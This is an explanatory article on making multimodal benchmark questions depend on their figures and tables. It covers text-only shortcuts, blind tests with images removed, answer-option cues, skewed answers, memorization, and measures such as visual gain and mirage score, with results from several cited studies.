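# Making multimodal benchmark questions depend on their figures and tables

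## What it means for a question to need its figure or table

Researchers use multimodal benchmarks, which are sets of test questions about images, to measure how well an AI model can read pictures and text together. Many of the questions are about photographs, and others are about the charts, diagrams and tables that present results in science, medicine and business. A benchmark measures this ability only if its questions depend on their images, but a model can answer many of them correctly without seeing the image.

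Suppose a bar chart shows how many tubs of ice cream a kiosk on an English beach sold in each month of one year. One question might be, "In which month did the kiosk sell the most: January, March, July or November?" A reader can answer this without the chart, because people buy ice cream in summer and July is the only summer month listed. A question that needs the chart is, "In which month did the kiosk sell about 400 tubs: April, May, September or October?" Knowing about ice cream and English weather is little help, so the reader has to find the four bars and compare them with the scale on the axis.

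An item is one test question with everything that belongs to it, which here means the image, the question text, the four answer options, any caption or other text that comes with the chart, and the reference answer, which the grader counts as correct (July for one question, September for the other). The wrong options are called distractors. The July item has a text-only shortcut, a way of reaching the reference answer without the image. The shortcut relies on a language prior, the expectation about likely answers that a model forms from its training text and the wording of the question. The distractors make the shortcut more effective. If the options were May, June, July and August, the prior would help much less.

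The models under test are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. In a common design, one component turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and a language model processes these alongside the words of the question. The language model has usually already been trained on a large amount of text, so it can use what it learned there to produce an answer even without an image.

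A benchmark score is the percentage of items that a model answers correctly. It directly measures performance only on those items, but people want to use it as evidence of a broader ability, such as reading charts. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, defines construct validity as the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon that the benchmark targets. A score also needs a floor for comparison. Chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options. For free-form answers it is close to zero, although always giving the most common answer may score considerably higher.

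### Necessary and sufficient

Saying that a question needs its figure combines two requirements. The image should be necessary, meaning that the answer can't be worked out from the text alone. It should also be sufficient in combination with the question, meaning that a careful reader can work out the answer from the two together. The July item meets only the sufficiency requirement. The September item meets both, but it could easily fail sufficiency if the numbers on the axis were too small to read, or if the September and October bars both stood near 400. A reader then couldn't get the answer from either the text or the chart. A blind test, in which researchers run the benchmark with the images removed and the question and options kept, can't distinguish this broken item from a good one, because the model has to guess on both.

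*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) offers a usable definition of sufficiency. The paper studies whether models decline to answer when they should, so it has to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Each item is a pair (I, q), where I is the image evidence and q is the question. An item is answerable if the evidence unambiguously supports an answer. It is unanswerable if the required information is missing or contradictory, or if several answers are equally defensible, as with the two bars near 400.

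A question needs its figure or table when a model can't use a shortcut to answer without it. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, define an exploitable non-visual shortcut as any pattern, whatever its origin, that makes the visual input redundant in a task meant to measure visual understanding. One of their examples is the question "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer from remembered appliance dimensions.

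Sufficiency is easier to check than necessity, since a person can try to answer the item. Necessity means that the item can't be answered from the text alone, and the person checking may have missed a way to do so. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran into this problem with questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They picked 175 multiple-choice items that clinicians agreed required the image, and they made sure that the text held no cues. The 2025 model GPT-5 scored 66.28% with the images and 37.71% without them, where chance was 20%.

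The clinicians may still have been right about what a doctor could know from the text. GPT-5 would get that blind score if it could reliably answer about 22% of the items and guessed at random on the rest. It would also get that score if it did modestly better than chance on every item, and we can't tell from the total which happened. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model drew on how common each diagnosis is, on words that tend to occur together, or on question-and-answer pairs it had memorized. A doctor who judges whether an item needs its image is probably asking whether the text settles the diagnosis, but text that only makes some answers more likely than others can also raise a benchmark score.

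### Degrees of dependence on the image

Madhusudhan and colleagues also sort questions into four levels by how much they depend on the picture. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, contains questions that they made unanswerable, some of them taken from MMMU, a widely used collection of college-level questions with images. To make a question unanswerable, they had to damage the evidence it relied on, so they first had to determine whether that evidence was in the picture or in the words. The kiosk question in the table below is invented, and the other examples are MMMU questions that they reprint.

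| Level | What the image contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decorative | Illustration only; the text is enough | The top of a 25-foot ladder slides down a wall at 1 foot per second. How fast is the bottom moving when it is 7 feet from the wall? |
| Partial | Cues that help, but that a solver can do without | What load can a five-pile foundation cap bear before the column punches through it? (The text lists most of the dimensions.) |
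| Essential | Critical information that the text lacks | The kiosk earns £2 on each tub. How much did it earn in September? |
| Exclusive | Everything; the text gives no supporting context | Find the voltage v2 in the circuit shown. |

The ladder question can be solved from its text alone, so a drawing of the ladder is decorative. If x is the distance of the bottom from the wall and y is the height of the top, then x² + y² = 25², so y is 24 feet when x is 7 feet. Differentiating shows that when the top slides down at 1 foot per second, the bottom moves at (24/7) × 1, or about 3.4 feet per second.

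Partial and essential figures are harder to tell apart. The foundation question gives the thickness of the cap, the strength of the concrete and the sizes of the column and piles, but not the distance between the piles. Madhusudhan and colleagues reworded the question and kept the picture unchanged, a treatment they reserved for decorative and partial items. Whether the question belongs in that group depends on an engineering convention. The listed sizes are enough if the engineer checks the concrete at a fixed distance from the column, but if the check extends to the piles, the solver has to take their spacing from the drawing.

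A single call to a language model assigned the levels by judging whether the question text held all the relevant information and whether the image was strictly necessary. When the call failed, simple rules treated numbers and formulas as evidence that the text was enough, and words such as "graph" or "figure" as evidence that the image was needed. These rules are rough at best. For example, the foundation question has plenty of numbers and also mentions a figure, so it meets both rules.

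A more serious limit is that the scale is based only on where information appears in the item, so it doesn't account for what a model remembers. The refrigerator question doesn't give a height and the July question doesn't give sales, so anyone sorting them by their text would probably call both essential or exclusive. Read strictly, the definition of "essential" excludes them, since it requires that the text alone cannot yield the answer, but applying it strictly requires knowing what the model already knows. The scale is a sensible way to do a first sort of a set of questions, but it can't replace a blind test.

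### Why figures and tables differ from photographs

A caption leaves out much of what a photograph shows. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which introduced one of the first large datasets of questions about images, gives a rough measure of how much this matters. People answered 40.81% of questions correctly when they had only the question, 57.47% when they also had a caption (tested on a smaller subset of questions), and 83.30% when they had the photograph instead. The caption provided about two-fifths of the improvement that the photograph did.

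Scientific papers, by contrast, normally state in words the claim that a figure supports. The caption names the trend, and the body text repeats the numbers that matter. If the kiosk chart came with the caption "Sales fell to 400 tubs in September", the September question would become a caption-answerable item, meaning one that can be answered from the caption. It would then test chart reading only for a model that didn't receive the caption. So whether a question needs its image depends on what else is in the input, and a question that is fair with the chart alone can become unfair when the whole paper is included. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) therefore told the question writers for *LABBench2*, a benchmark of biology research tasks, that the paper's main text must not answer a figure question.

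With tables the difficulty goes deeper, because a table can travel as text in its own right. Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TABVERSE*, put the same 700 questions to models with the table supplied either as HTML, the markup language of web pages, or as an image rendered from that HTML. They had kept only questions that the table alone could answer. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview scored 65.71% from the text and 65.43% from the image, a difference of two questions. GPT-5.2 scored 57.43% and 54.57%. (The overall level means little, since half of the questions are ones that these two models mostly got wrong in an earlier run on images.)

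Smaller models showed a larger gap between text and image, and the gap did not always favor the same format. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 did seven points better from the text, while the much smaller SmolVLM2 did eight points better from the image. *ViTaB-A* (2026) also found that models often answer more accurately from text formats, although they were better at identifying the cells that support an answer when the table was an image.

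A question can therefore need a table without needing an image of it. Ahsan and colleagues' questions are about the contents of their tables, which the markup contains as fully as the picture does. Some tables, however, also hold information in their appearance. *TABLET* (2025) introduces a set of questions about visually rich tables that require both the table's structure and its visual cues. A simple case would be adding up the cells shaded red, which is impossible from a plain-text copy that has lost the shading.

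A benchmark of reasoning over tables can supply them as markup without weakening the test, but claims about reading images require pixel-only items, whose answers appear in the image and in none of the text available to the model. The same distinction applies to a chart when the model also receives its data in a spreadsheet or text description.

### The first tests with part of the input withheld

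Checks of this kind are older than today's VLMs. Agrawal and colleagues told their question writers to ask only things that required the image, then trained some models on the questions alone. The best of these scored 50.39% on free-form answers, compared with 57.75% for the same design with access to the image. Answering "yes" to everything scored 29.66%. Three years later, two groups ran the equivalent test on natural language inference, a text task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words of the hypothesis alone. On the best-known dataset it chose the right label 67.0% of the time, against 34.3% for always choosing the most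 common label. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues, such as using words like "nobody" or "never" when they needed a contradiction. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested ten datasets, and on six of them a hypothesis-only model did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. They argued that dependence on both sentences is a necessary condition of the task, or at least a desirable one, which is the necessity requirement applied to a premise instead of a picture.

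### What is at stake

The requirement matters most when a score is used to support a claim about expertise. Laurent and colleagues present LABBench2 as a measure of real-world ability at useful scientific tasks. In medicine, developers use image benchmarks to compare models with doctors, and some have claimed that their models did better. To test such comparisons, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

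That score can't measure skill at reading X-rays, since the model never received one. The multimodal models may still have been reading the images, but a high score on this benchmark is poor evidence that they were.

Background knowledge can be a legitimate part of expertise, as when a doctor combines a patient's history with a scan to make a diagnosis. Poliak and colleagues similarly allow that knowledge about the world may be a legitimate part of understanding language, though quirks in how people wrote a dataset are harder to defend. But a prior describes the usual case, and people look at a scan or a plot largely to find out whether they are dealing with the usual case. If the kiosk had closed for repairs in July, July would still be the most likely answer based on the prior alone. A benchmark made up mostly of questions that can be answered correctly from the prior contains few such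 exceptions, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how a model will handle them.

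## How a model can answer without seeing the picture

The July question in the previous section has a shortcut because a model can use general knowledge about when people buy ice cream. Other shortcuts need no knowledge of the subject. Brown and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based shortcuts, which come from a model's pretraining on large amounts of text, from statistical shortcuts, which come from regularities in a benchmark's questions and answers. Question writers need finer categories because the remedies differ. The table lists five types of shortcut, with invented examples about the kiosk.

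| Route | What the model relies on | How it could answer a question about the kiosk |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts about the subject | Ice cream sells best in summer. |
| Question wording | Information in the question | The question asks which month "of the school holidays" had the highest sales. |
| Option cues | The form of the options | One option is "July, at the height of the season", and the others are single words. |
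| Skewed answers | How often each answer is correct in this benchmark | The answer to most of its "which month" questions is July. |
| Memorization | A copy of the item or chart in the training data | The chart and its sales figures were on a website that the model trained on. |

A caption or the body text of a paper can also contain the answer, if the model receives it.

### General knowledge

Questions about standard textbook diagrams are easy to answer from memory. The Krebs cycle, a series of reactions that cells use to release energy, has the same steps in every biochemistry textbook. A model that has learned the cycle can answer "Which molecule does the diagram show after citrate?" without seeing the diagram.

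*KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,466 questions from Korean exams, includes an item whose image is an extract from a regulation on quarrying in mountain areas, with two numbers blanked out. The question names the law and the subject of the rule, and the options are pairs of numbers, such as 45 degrees and a ratio of 1:0.5. A model that remembers the regulation can fill in the blanks from the question and options alone. The image barely helps a model that doesn't remember the regulation, because the numbers it needs are blanked out. The item therefore tests knowledge of Korean law much more than the ability to read a document.

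Questions about everyday objects have the same problem. VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos of indoor scenes, includes questions about the longest dimension of various objects in centimeters. Its dishwashers average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so 90 is nearly always a good answer. Its ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so a typical value will often be far off. A model therefore needs the video much more for ceiling lights than for dishwashers, even though the questions are worded the same way.

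A model can answer many academic benchmark questions from knowledge alone. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. They attribute this mostly to pretrained knowledge, because training a text-only model on part of MMMU's questions and answers barely improved its score on the rest.

### The wording of the question

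The question can also supply much of the evidence that the picture was supposed to provide. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, measured this on 7,706 multiple-choice questions with images from six medical datasets. They gave 13 configurations of open-weight models different parts of each item and averaged the scores:

| Input | Average score |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
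| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

Random guessing would score about 22%. Adding the question to the options raised the score by 24 points, and then adding the image raised it by fewer than nine. Without the question text, adding the image raised the score by about 14 points, which suggests that the text often points to the same diagnosis as the scan. The 24-point gain also combines two ways of answering without the image, because a question about symptoms gives the model both clues and something to apply its medical knowledge to.

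One of these items describes a 14-year-old girl with pain in the lower left of her abdomen and asks for the diagnosis. The correct option, "Isolated torsion of the left fallopian tube", is the only one of the five that mentions the left side. The left-sided pain also practically rules out one distractor, "Acute appendicitis (for right-sided disease)". A careful test-taker could narrow the options without knowing any medicine.

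Matching words can also mislead a model. Another item is about a 77-year-old man with known valvular heart disease. Without the images, a model chose "Valvular and great vessel calcifications" instead of the correct answer, dystrophic calcification. It answered correctly with the images, but one of them was a table that contained the words "Dystrophic calcification", and the model cited that table in its explanation.

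If an item's answer is printed in its image, a blind test would count the item as needing the image, even though the model only needs it to read the answer. Wang and colleagues examined 4,122 cases with writing in their images and judged that the writing revealed or strongly suggested the answer in 65. That share is small, but these were medical images, and charts and scientific diagrams usually have many more labels.

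Some clues in the question work through stereotypes. In one item, the whole question is "What is the diagnosis?", followed by five diseases. Without the image, GPT-5.4-mini correctly chose sarcoidosis and described swollen lymph nodes that it couldn't have seen. When Wang and colleagues added the sentence "The patient is uninsured and reports limited financial resources", the model switched to tuberculosis. They chose this example because the effect was clear, and it isn't typical. When they removed or neutralized social and personal details in 302 other items, the average change ranged across model families from a loss of 1.29 points to a gain of 0.26.

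Lee and colleagues approached the question from the other direction, by looking at items that a model had already solved blind. Removing the images lowered Gemini-3-Flash from 45.15% to 20.43% and GPT-5-Mini from 21.32% to 9.75%. (The scores with images match these models' results on a subset of 627 especially hard questions, so the test apparently used that subset.) They then read the 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini had answered correctly without images and found four recurring patterns:

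- The text already gives most of the conditions that determine the answer, and the image adds little.
- The model can infer the answer from strong expectations about the subject, or by eliminating options.
- The structure of the options, the form of the numbers or the standard layout of a type of diagram is enough to reconstruct the answer.
- In some quantitative science questions, the symbols and conditions in the text determine the reasoning, and the image only provides context.

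The ladder question in the previous section fits the last of these, and a question about the Krebs cycle could fit either of the middle two. Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the 60 items showed each pattern. Some of the 60 were probably lucky guesses. More than four-fifths of the questions in the full benchmark are multiple-choice with a single answer, so random guessing would probably have scored higher than 9.75%. The inspection can't establish how GPT-5-Mini actually solved these items, so the list only describes ways a model could have solved them.

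### Cues in the answer options

Writers of multiple-choice questions tend to take more care over the correct option than over the distractors, which can make the correct option easier to guess. One item in the medical audit has five options: an indirect caroticocavernous fistula, a type-A caroticocavernous fistula, a neoplasm, an inflammatory pseudotumor and orbital cellulitis. Two of these are types of the same condition, so even someone who doesn't know what a caroticocavernous fistula is might suspect that one of them is the answer. One of them is, and guessing between the two raises the chance of being correct from 20% to 50%.

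In the options-only condition, the models scored seven to eight points above chance. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to guess from the options, simple measurements of them (such as length) and the name of the dataset. It did better, scoring 38.12% overall and 57.78% on MedThinkVQA, one of the six datasets, where chance is 20%. The options evidently contain more clues than an ordinary model uses.

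One study tested which cues matter by making small edits that removed one cue at a time and kept the correct answer the same. It ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each version.

| Cue | Edit | Edited questions | Points lost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is longer than all the others | Lengthen one or two distractors | 306 | 6.58 (5.59 to 7.60) |
| Only the correct option has a phrase about place, direction, source or range | Give distractors similar phrasing, or reword the correct option | 101 | 4.77 (3.70 to 5.86) |
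| Distractors contain absolute words such as "only", "never" or "all" | Replace the absolute claim with a more ordinary wrong one | 101 | 3.50 (1.79 to 5.18) |

Absolute words such as "never" help a model guess the answer without seeing the picture, because sweeping claims are usually false. An experienced test-taker would be inclined to reject the option "The kiosk never sold fewer than 400 tubs in any month" before looking at the chart.

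The length experiment gives fairly good evidence that scores did not fall after an edit only because the new version was harder to understand. Models chose the lengthened distractors 9.47 points more often after the edit and the untouched distractors 2.87 points less often. When the correct option was shortened instead, models that had only the options chose it 6.79 points less often. Longer wording may still have made some distractors more plausible, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Medical experts reviewed 150 of the edits across the three cues and judged 142 valid, with minor concerns about the other eight.

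These losses apply only to questions that had the cue, so they shouldn't be subtracted from a whole benchmark's score. The length edits covered about 4% of the audited questions, all with the longest option as the correct answer. A model that prefers long options loses points wherever a distractor is the longest. The correct option was the single longest one in 38.5% of MedThinkVQA's questions, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance, and in 32.1% of the questions from the *JAMA* Clinical Challenge, where chance is about 25%. In the other four datasets the figure was close to chance or below it, so always choosing the longest option would gain little or nothing there.

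Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent several ways of answering without the image at once. They filtered and repaired 4,432 candidate questions from three of the datasets to produce a set of 1,000. On this set, the blind score was 5.21% and the options-only score was 12.33%, both well below chance, probably because the procedure favored questions that models get wrong. The score with all the input was only 26.59%. The images now make a much larger difference, but the set has other problems. A panel of medical experts classified 70 errors from a development sample, and the largest group (29) came from faults in the items or data.

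### Skewed answers and templates

A benchmark's answers can be predictable even when each question looks fair on its own. Brown and colleagues found that over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions, which ask things like how many chairs are in a room, have the answer "2". A model that always answers "2" would therefore get most of them right without seeing the video.

They found an even stranger pattern in CV-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about images. Some questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the correct answer in none of its 42. Choosing the books every time would score 94% on those 64 questions, where a coin toss would score about 50%. General knowledge wouldn't suggest this rule, at least not so strongly, because it reflects the particular images and pairs of objects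 in the benchmark.

Templates make patterns in the answers easier to learn. Most of VSI-Bench's questions come from a program that fills the blanks in a fixed sentence with objects and measurements from the scene. Because the wording is always the same, a model can link each object directly to its usual answers. Room sizes cluster around a typical value, and some objects tend to have particular places in the sequence when a question asks for the order in which objects appear in the video.

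A model can learn these patterns without seeing the test if its training data came from a similar process. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms, and fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video, a gain of 20.4 points. Without the video it rose from 25.9 to 44.7, a gain of 18.8. A team that tested only with the video might easily conclude that its model had become much better at judging space.

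Aishwarya Agrawal, Dhruv Batra and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that models follow answer frequencies. They did so with VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), a dataset they introduced in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. It reuses the questions and photographs of the VQA dataset but splits them differently between training and test, so that each type of question has different common answers in the two sets.

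Suppose dogs are usually white in the training photographs and usually black in the test photographs. A model that has learned to answer "white" whenever someone asks about a dog's color will do badly, though it would have done well on an ordinary test with the same proportion of white dogs as the training data. A model that looks at the dog should do about equally well on both tests. In practice, the models of the time scored much lower on the new split than on the original one, which means that a good part of their earlier success had depended on answer frequencies.

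The method needs a training set that the designer can rearrange. Most benchmarks for current VLMs have only a test set, and the models' expectations come from training data that the designer doesn't control. VQA-CP also reveals faults in what a model learned from its training data, not faults in the test itself, such as the one in the books and bookcases example. Brown and colleagues therefore look for patterns by fitting text-only models to the test set.

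### Memorized items and charts

Many benchmarks use published exams, papers and charts, so a model may have been trained on an item or its figure and could answer from memory. Memorization is harder to demonstrate than the other routes because outsiders rarely know what was in a model's training data. Redrawing a chart with different data can help, since the remembered answer is then wrong.

Lee and colleagues tested for memorization directly. They gave three models the image and the first 35% of a question and asked them to continue the text. They used only long questions because short ones often start with generic instructions. In half of the runs, they added the name and year of the exam as a hint. Another model rated each continuation from 0 to 100 for faithfulness to the original. Gemini-3-Flash averaged between 6.5 and 18.6, depending on the exam and the hint, and the hint didn't consistently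 raise its scores. GPT-5-Mini refused at least 94% of the time, and Gemini-3-Pro refused in most cases.

Lee and colleagues fairly conclude that there is no strong evidence of memorization, but the test could easily have missed it. A refusal is not evidence of what the model does or doesn't remember. A model might also know which answer goes with a question without being able to recite the question. KMMMU's designers started with 68,214 questions and removed any that at least one of four models answered correctly with the image. This would have removed many of the questions those models had memorized, so the result may not apply to benchmarks that keep published questions unfiltered.

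### Which routes grow with model size

Larger language models know more, so they should be better at answering from knowledge. Brown and colleagues tested three sizes of the VLM LLaVA-OneVision, with and without vision. On MMMU, the score without vision rose with the size of the language model, and using a larger language model raised the score more than adding vision did. On VSI-Bench, the score without vision stayed flat, and the gains came from vision. This makes sense because knowing more facts doesn't help a model work out how many chairs are in an unseen room, or that the usual answer on this benchmark is "2". However, the VSI-Bench score is an average over several kinds of question, so it could hide some improvement on those where knowledge helps, such as estimating the size of a dishwasher.

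The medical audit shows a similar contrast within one set of questions. The table gives scores for four sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, and for three versions of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Options only | Question and options | Image, question and options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 25.1% | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 27.6% | 47.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 29.4% | 50.7% | 58.3% |
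| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 31.4% | 56.6% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 25.8% | 40.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.6% | 54.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 61.6% | 73.3% |

Qwen3.5's blind score rises by 19 points from the smallest model in the table to the largest, while its options-only score rises by six. The options-only score doesn't keep rising with size, since a 122-billion-parameter version scored 27.7%. The larger models also gain more from the image. For Qwen3.5, the difference between the last two columns grows from about 3 points to about 11, so a rising blind score doesn't mean that a model has stopped using pictures.

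Reliance on option length shows no such clear trend. Removing the length cue lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 1.8 points, too few to distinguish from zero, compared with 6.3 for GPT-5.4-nano and 10.7 for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. But the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, a medical model, lost 9.3 points, and the 4-billion-parameter version lost 8.0.

A model's ability to exploit skewed answers depends more on its training data than on its size. Training on ten thousand similar questions raised a 7-billion-parameter model's blind score on VSI-Bench by 18.8 points, while using a larger language model did not improve the score. A designer who runs a blind test with an old or small model will underestimate how many questions a current model can answer from knowledge. A larger model would correct that, but it could still miss the skewed answers if it had never trained on similar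 questions.

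## Measuring how much of a score survives without the picture

A blind test gives a benchmark designer a more realistic floor than chance, because a model without the image can still use its general knowledge and the wording of the question. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2019), in *Shifting the Baseline*, argued for such floors in tasks where a software agent moves through a building and sometimes answers questions about it. Researchers usually compared these agents with baselines that acted at random or always gave the most common answer. Thomason and colleagues instead compared them with the same model trained on only one type of input. They replaced the other input with vectors of zeros, which left the architecture and the number of parameters unchanged.

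The choice of baseline can change how much the images seem to help. On EQA, which asks questions such as "What color is the bathtub?", the full model scored 64.0%, while a simple baseline that always gives the most common answer scored 19.8%. A model trained on the questions alone scored 48.8%, partly because half of the bathtubs were grey. The images therefore added about 15 points over the question-only model, rather than the 44 points measured against the simple baseline. On IQUAD V1, whose designers had randomized the scenes, the question-only model scored 41.7%, the same as the simple baseline, and the full model scored 88.3%.

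Most evaluators now test a finished VLM without retraining it, which takes much less compute but can miss the skewed answers described in the previous section.

### Running the test

The evaluator runs the same model on every item with the image and again without it. The evaluator may have to substitute something for the image, and the choice of substitute can affect the result.

| Replacement | Advantage | Possible problem |
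|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Leaves only the text | The model may notice and refuse to answer. |
| White image | Works with software that requires an image | A blank picture can suggest answers such as "none" or "0". |
| Random noise | Doesn't look like an empty scene | It is unlike the images that models usually receive. |
| Unrelated image | Looks like normal input | It can supply misleading evidence. |

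Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, tested models with no image, a white image and a noise image, then averaged the three scores into one baseline. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) uses unrelated images as well as blank and noisy ones. Separate scores are less convenient than an average but more informative, since a model might refuse to answer when the image is missing and guess when it is white.

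When the image is removed, the rest of the input should stay the same. Asadi and colleagues kept their prompts unchanged, including phrases such as "based on the provided image(s)". Their prompts also named the benchmark, which raised Gemini-3-Pro's scores without images on MicroVQA (microscopy questions) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical questions). An evaluator who names the benchmark in only one of the two runs would therefore mix that effect with the effect of the image. If the model normally receives a caption, the caption should stay too, and a further run without it would show how many items can be answered from the caption.

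Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort with images but at medium effort without them, because high effort sometimes produced endless loops. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two effort levels on the datasets where they compared both.

Counting refusals as wrong can lower a model's blind score. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 four-option questions and answers 30 of the other 60 correctly, for a score of 30%. Guessing on the 40 it refused would probably have added 10 correct answers and raised the score to 40%. A designer who wants to know how many items have shortcuts should instruct the model to choose an option both with and without the picture, or at least report refusals separately.

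Detecting refusals in free-form answers usually requires a second model as a judge, because a missing image can be pointed out in many ways. *Detect Before You Leap* uses GPT-4o mini for this, and Asadi and colleagues use GPT-5 with almost the same instructions. Both judges look for any mention of a missing image or any sign of uncertainty. A prompt that asks for only the option letter gives the tested model little chance to express either.

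The number of samples per question depends on what the designer wants to know. A single run over 1,730 questions gives a blind score near 50% with a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points, which is precise enough for most purposes. A single run is much less informative about any particular question, because a random guesser gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time. With eight independent tries per question, the guesser would be right more than half the time on only about 3% of questions. A model's guesses aren't independent, though. It may favor option B on every try, so the evaluator should shuffle the options between tries.

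### Calculating the measures

Let A be the score with the image, B the score without it (the blind score), and c the chance level, all as fractions. For example, Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU whose designers had filtered out questions that text-only models could answer. GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of the 1,730 questions correctly without images, so B is 0.479. Asadi and colleagues report its score with images as 76.0%, so A is 0.760.

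| Measure | Formula | GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Visual gain | A − B | 28.1 points |
| Mirage score | B / A | 63% |
| Visual reliance ratio | (A − B) / (1 − B) | 54% |
| Mirage score corrected for chance | (B − c) / (A − c) | 45%, if c is 0.25 |

Fu and colleagues report "visual dependence", which is 1 minus the mirage score, or 37% here. The visual reliance ratio comes from *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark about inconsistencies in scientific papers. The ratio divides the visual gain by the most a model could gain over its blind score. GPT-5.1 could have gained 52.1 points, and it gained 28.1 with the images.

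The chance correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the items and guesses at random on the rest. If c is the probability of guessing correctly, the model's score is k + (1 − k)c, so k = (score − c) / (1 − c). With four options, c is 0.25, and GPT-5.1 would know about 68% of the answers with the images and 31% without them, so about 45% (31/68) of its corrected score remains without the images. The visual reliance ratio doesn't change under this correction, because the correction divides both its numerator and denominator by 1 − c.

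Getting c right is difficult. MMMU-Pro has a four-option version, a ten-option version and a "vision" version, which puts the question inside the image. Asadi and colleagues state that they used four options. However, their scores with images for GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro are identical to those in Google DeepMind's comparison table for Gemini 3 Pro. For a related model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the MMMU-Pro score as an average of the ten-option and vision versions. The 76.0% may therefore come from a harder test than the 47.9%.

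Another result suggests a mismatch. When Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without images, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score with images rose only from 68.0% to 68.2%. If both scores came from the same version, the model would have answered about 68% of the removed questions correctly with the image, hardly more than the 66% it had answered correctly without it.

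If the versions differ, each score needs its own correction for chance. systems-analysis.ru's *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* gives chance as 12.8% for the ten-option version and 12.4% for the vision version. The corrected mirage score falls from 45% to 42% if we use the average of these for the score with images and 25% for the blind score. The real figure could be even lower, because GPT-5.1 would probably score above 76.0% with images on the four-option version. The same problem affects the uncorrected measures, so 63% is more likely to be too high than too low.

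The 2024 benchmark MMStar introduced two measures that try to separate the benefit of images from the effect of leaked test questions. Its multimodal gain is A − B, the same as visual gain. Its multimodal leakage is B − T, or zero if that is negative, where T is the score of the language model from which the developers built the VLM. If the VLM scores higher without images than its original language model, the test questions may have been in its multimodal training data. The VLM may also have become better at answering questions in general, so positive leakage suggests exposure to the test questions but doesn't prove it. Calculating leakage requires access to the original language model, which outsiders don't have for GPT-5.1.

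### What models score without images

In a March 2026 study, Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro and two video question sets) and three medical or biological ones (MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and VQA-RAD, on radiology). On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones toward the high end.

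Guessing accounts for some of this. VQA-RAD's test questions all have yes-or-no answers, so a model that scores 70% with the images would have a mirage score of 71% if it guessed at random without them. Comparing mirage scores is therefore risky when benchmarks have different numbers of answer options.

The study also gives the number of questions that three of the models answered blind on three of the benchmarks. Dividing by the scores with images gives these mirage scores:

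| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 63% | 73% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 67% | 75% | 49% |
| MicroVQA | 71% | 71% | 47% |

Most of these are below the 70–80% average. Two also conflict with the study's claim that the blind score exceeded the visual gain for every model on every benchmark. That would mean every mirage score was above 50%, but Gemini-3-Pro's scores on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA are just below 50%. The counts may come from a separate set of runs. Even so, Gemini-3-Pro kept about half of its accuracy on these three benchmarks without the images, which is a lot for tests of visual understanding.

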